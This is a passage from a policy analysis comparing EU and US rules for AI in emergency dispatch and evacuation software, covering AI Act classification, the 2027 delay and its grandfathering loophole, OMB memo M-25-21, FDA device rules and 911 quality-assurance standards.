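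The other possible category is AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic, which point 2 of Annex III covers. Under the Commission's draft interpretation, such a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure and be used by an organisation that a member state has formally designated as critical. The draft includes software that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights, partly because a malfunction could cause accidents, but excludes software that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change.

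Applied to evacuation, the draft suggests the following:

| Evacuation software | Emergency dispatch, point 5(d) | Road traffic, point 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends buses or rescue crews to people who cannot leave alone | Probably covered | Probably not |
| Changes traffic lights to speed up an evacuation | Probably not | Covered if a designated road operator uses it |
| Recommends routes to an emergency manager | Probably not | Probably not |
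| Estimates clearance time | Probably not | Probably not |
| Sends an evacuation alert when a fire reaches a preset line | Probably not | Probably not |
| Gives drivers directions on their phones | Probably not | Probably not |

An automatic evacuation trigger in Altadena could have sent thousands of people onto the road by mistake, so it is surprising that Europe's high-risk rules might not cover a similar system. A product that both issued alerts and recommended where to send crews would be easier to classify as high-risk, because regulators would assess the product as a whole.

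The road traffic category can arguably also be read more broadly. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect either the infrastructure or people's health and safety. That could include an evacuation router, which is meant to protect people even if it does nothing for the road. The 2026 amendment also defines a safety function as one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. But a court would have to decide whether advising an emergency manager amounts to managing road traffic, and the draft's requirement for a designated operator would exclude many local emergency agencies.

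A router classified as road traffic software would carry fewer protections than one classified as dispatch software. Road traffic counts as critical infrastructure, which is exempt from both the duty to assess fundamental rights and the right to an explanation. Article 27 would not, for example, require anyone to assess the risk that the router would keep sending people without cars to pick-up points they could not reach.

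The Commission could propose a wider category. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in a May 2026 review, the Commission noted proposals to cover systems that keep infrastructure running reliably, but considered it premature to change the list.

### The delay until December 2027

The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, moved the date for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A dispatch tool that is also a medical device could fall into either group, depending on whether device law requires an outside assessment.

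Lawmakers mainly argued that companies and regulators were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and national authorities were late setting up their own arrangements. The classification guidelines were due on 2 February 2026 but came out in May. More than 110 businesses in the EU were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

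This argument is somewhat persuasive for dispatch software. A small company can comply without a standard, but it would have to work out what counts as effective oversight, and countries might disagree about the answer. An ambulance service might then abandon a useful tool because it could not tell whether using it was legal.

The Commission first proposed starting the rules only once the standards were ready, or in December 2027 at the latest, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Companies now know when the rules start, but most of the standards could still be missing by then.

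Critics object that the delay gives companies more time to release systems under lighter rules. In general, a high-risk system released before the start date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole" and warned that it encourages companies to release their riskiest systems early (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said that a hiring system released before the start date could stay outside its rules indefinitely.

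The loophole is narrower for emergency services because the law sets a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Soares reported the deadline in April as 31 December 2030, but the Official Journal lists the earlier date.

| First release of the design | Intended user | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027, no significant change since | Public authority | By 2 August 2030 |
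| Before 2 December 2027, no significant change since | Private organisation | Possibly never |
| Before 2 December 2027, significantly changed later | Either | When the change takes effect, once the rules have started |
| On or after 2 December 2027 | Either | From the start |

The exception covers a software design, not just the copies already in use. A company that lawfully sells one copy before the date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards. A public dispatch centre could therefore buy an old design in 2029 and not have to comply until 2030. A private company answering emergency calls under contract might claim that it is not a public authority and so has no deadline.

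The 2030 deadline was already in the original Act, and the delay did not move it. The delay gave companies another 16 months to release a design that qualifies for the exception. The deadline for public authorities now falls 32 months after the rules start, and during that time two neighbouring ambulance services could have very different duties for similar software.

The exception may also discourage maintenance. The Swedish model showed signs of decline within months, and its developers retrained it twice. The amendment ends the exception after a significant change in design but does not define "significant change", so a company may be unsure whether retraining counts. To avoid the full set of duties, some companies may wait too long to retrain an ageing model.

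### American rules

Federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI used for safety-critical functions in emergency services is high-impact. As in Europe, having a person in charge does not by itself remove a system from the category.

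Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and assess its purpose, benefits, data and risks. It must also train operators, provide suitable human oversight, monitor performance and give affected people a way to seek a remedy. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place. They can grant waivers, and small temporary pilots can be exempt under certain conditions.

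The words "real world" don't clearly require a test on live events, though they sound more demanding than the AI Act's rules. An agency could argue that recent records from its own call centre reflect real conditions well enough. The memorandum also sets no minimum rate at which overseers must correct errors.

Its larger limitation is that it covers only federal agencies. It would apply to a National Park Service dispatch centre, for example, but not to the city and county centres that answer most 911 calls. Seattle and New Orleans therefore did not have to meet its requirements.

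The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can influence local centres indirectly by regulating the products companies sell them. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports health professionals' decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, treats critical, time-sensitive decisions as a poor fit for this exemption because professionals may not have enough time for such a review. The 2022 version also warned that urgency increases automation bias, but the experiments described earlier had mixed results on this.

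A cardiac arrest alert that call-takers must act on in seconds would be hard to fit within the exemption. The exemption also might not apply because it is for health professionals, and many American call-takers are not nurses or paramedics. But software outside the exemption must still meet the legal definition of a device before the FDA can regulate it. The vendor of a ranking tool could argue that it allocates vehicles and does not diagnose or treat anyone, so it is unclear whether the FDA would regulate every product of this kind.

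Even if the FDA did review dispatch software, it would not necessarily require a trial. Companies bring many devices to market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, and for software the evidence often comes from past records. The FDA also reviews the product, not the staffing or training of the county that buys it.

No state appears to have passed a law on how accurate AI in 911 centres must be or how to test it, but some general laws affect particular uses. Since January 2026, a general Texas law has required government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. That seems to apply to an automated agent on a non-emergency line, but not to a prompt on a dispatcher's screen, because the caller is speaking to a person. Anti-discrimination laws also apply to emergency services, but they do not specify how a centre should compare error rates between groups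 of callers. Local rules such as Seattle's surveillance ordinance can cover some of what these laws leave out if the city applies them.

Professional standards were mostly written for human call-takers. The National Emergency Number Association (NENA) recommends that centres answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. An AI system can help a centre meet these targets while misjudging the calls it answers. NENA and APCO also have a joint standard on quality assurance, under which centres review a sample of at least 2% of calls. Such a sample would catch common mistakes by AI but few rare ones. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 recommendations a year, and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake:

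Mistakes in the year = 10,000 / 1,000 = 10

Expected mistakes in a 2% sample = 10 × 0.02 = 0.2

The centre would expect to find one such mistake every five years. It would do better to focus on cases where the patient got worse or the dispatcher overruled the software. APCO's AI standard, still in preparation, could recommend this, but professional standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

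### One ranking tool, three buyers

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks patients waiting for ambulances. On past records from one region, the software put the sicker patient first in 72% of comparisons. The company has never run it on live calls. Dispatchers can overrule it, and the manual warns them about automation bias.

The table lists what each buyer would have to show, assuming the company first releases the product after 2 December 2027 and no medical device rules apply.

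| | Public ambulance service in the EU | US federal agency | US county 911 centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of performance | Instructions stating the provider's accuracy results; the provider must hold the test records | Testing before use that reflects expected real-world results | Whatever the county asks for |
| Oversight | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Trained operators and suitable human oversight | Local policy |
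| Assessment before use | Risks to people's rights, oversight arrangements and ways to complain | Purpose, benefits, data quality and risks | None, unless a state or local rule requires it |
| Information for patients | Notice that AI is involved, and an explanation in some cases | A way to seek a remedy, where appropriate | Usually none for a tool that only dispatchers see |
| Checks after launch | Monitoring, logs and reports of serious incidents | Continuing monitoring | The centre's own quality review |
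| Live trial | Not required | Not clearly required | Not required |
| Share of mistakes that dispatchers correct | Not clearly required | Not clearly required | Not required |

The European service would have the most paperwork and the best chance of finding a problem. It could see how the company had measured accuracy, and it would have to consider which patients the software might harm. But the 72% figure would still be based on another region's records. If the local nurses wrote shorter notes, the software might do much worse, and the service might find out only by monitoring patients whose care already depended on the software.

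Any of the three buyers could have complete files on training and override procedures without knowing whether its dispatchers overturn more correct rankings than wrong ones. Dispatchers in the Swedish trial may have overturned more correct ones.

A county can ask for more than the law requires by writing it into the contract. It could insist on a silent trial with its own calls, access to the logs and notice of every update. If the company also sells in Europe, the county could request the instructions and test reports the company had to prepare there, which would take little effort to share.
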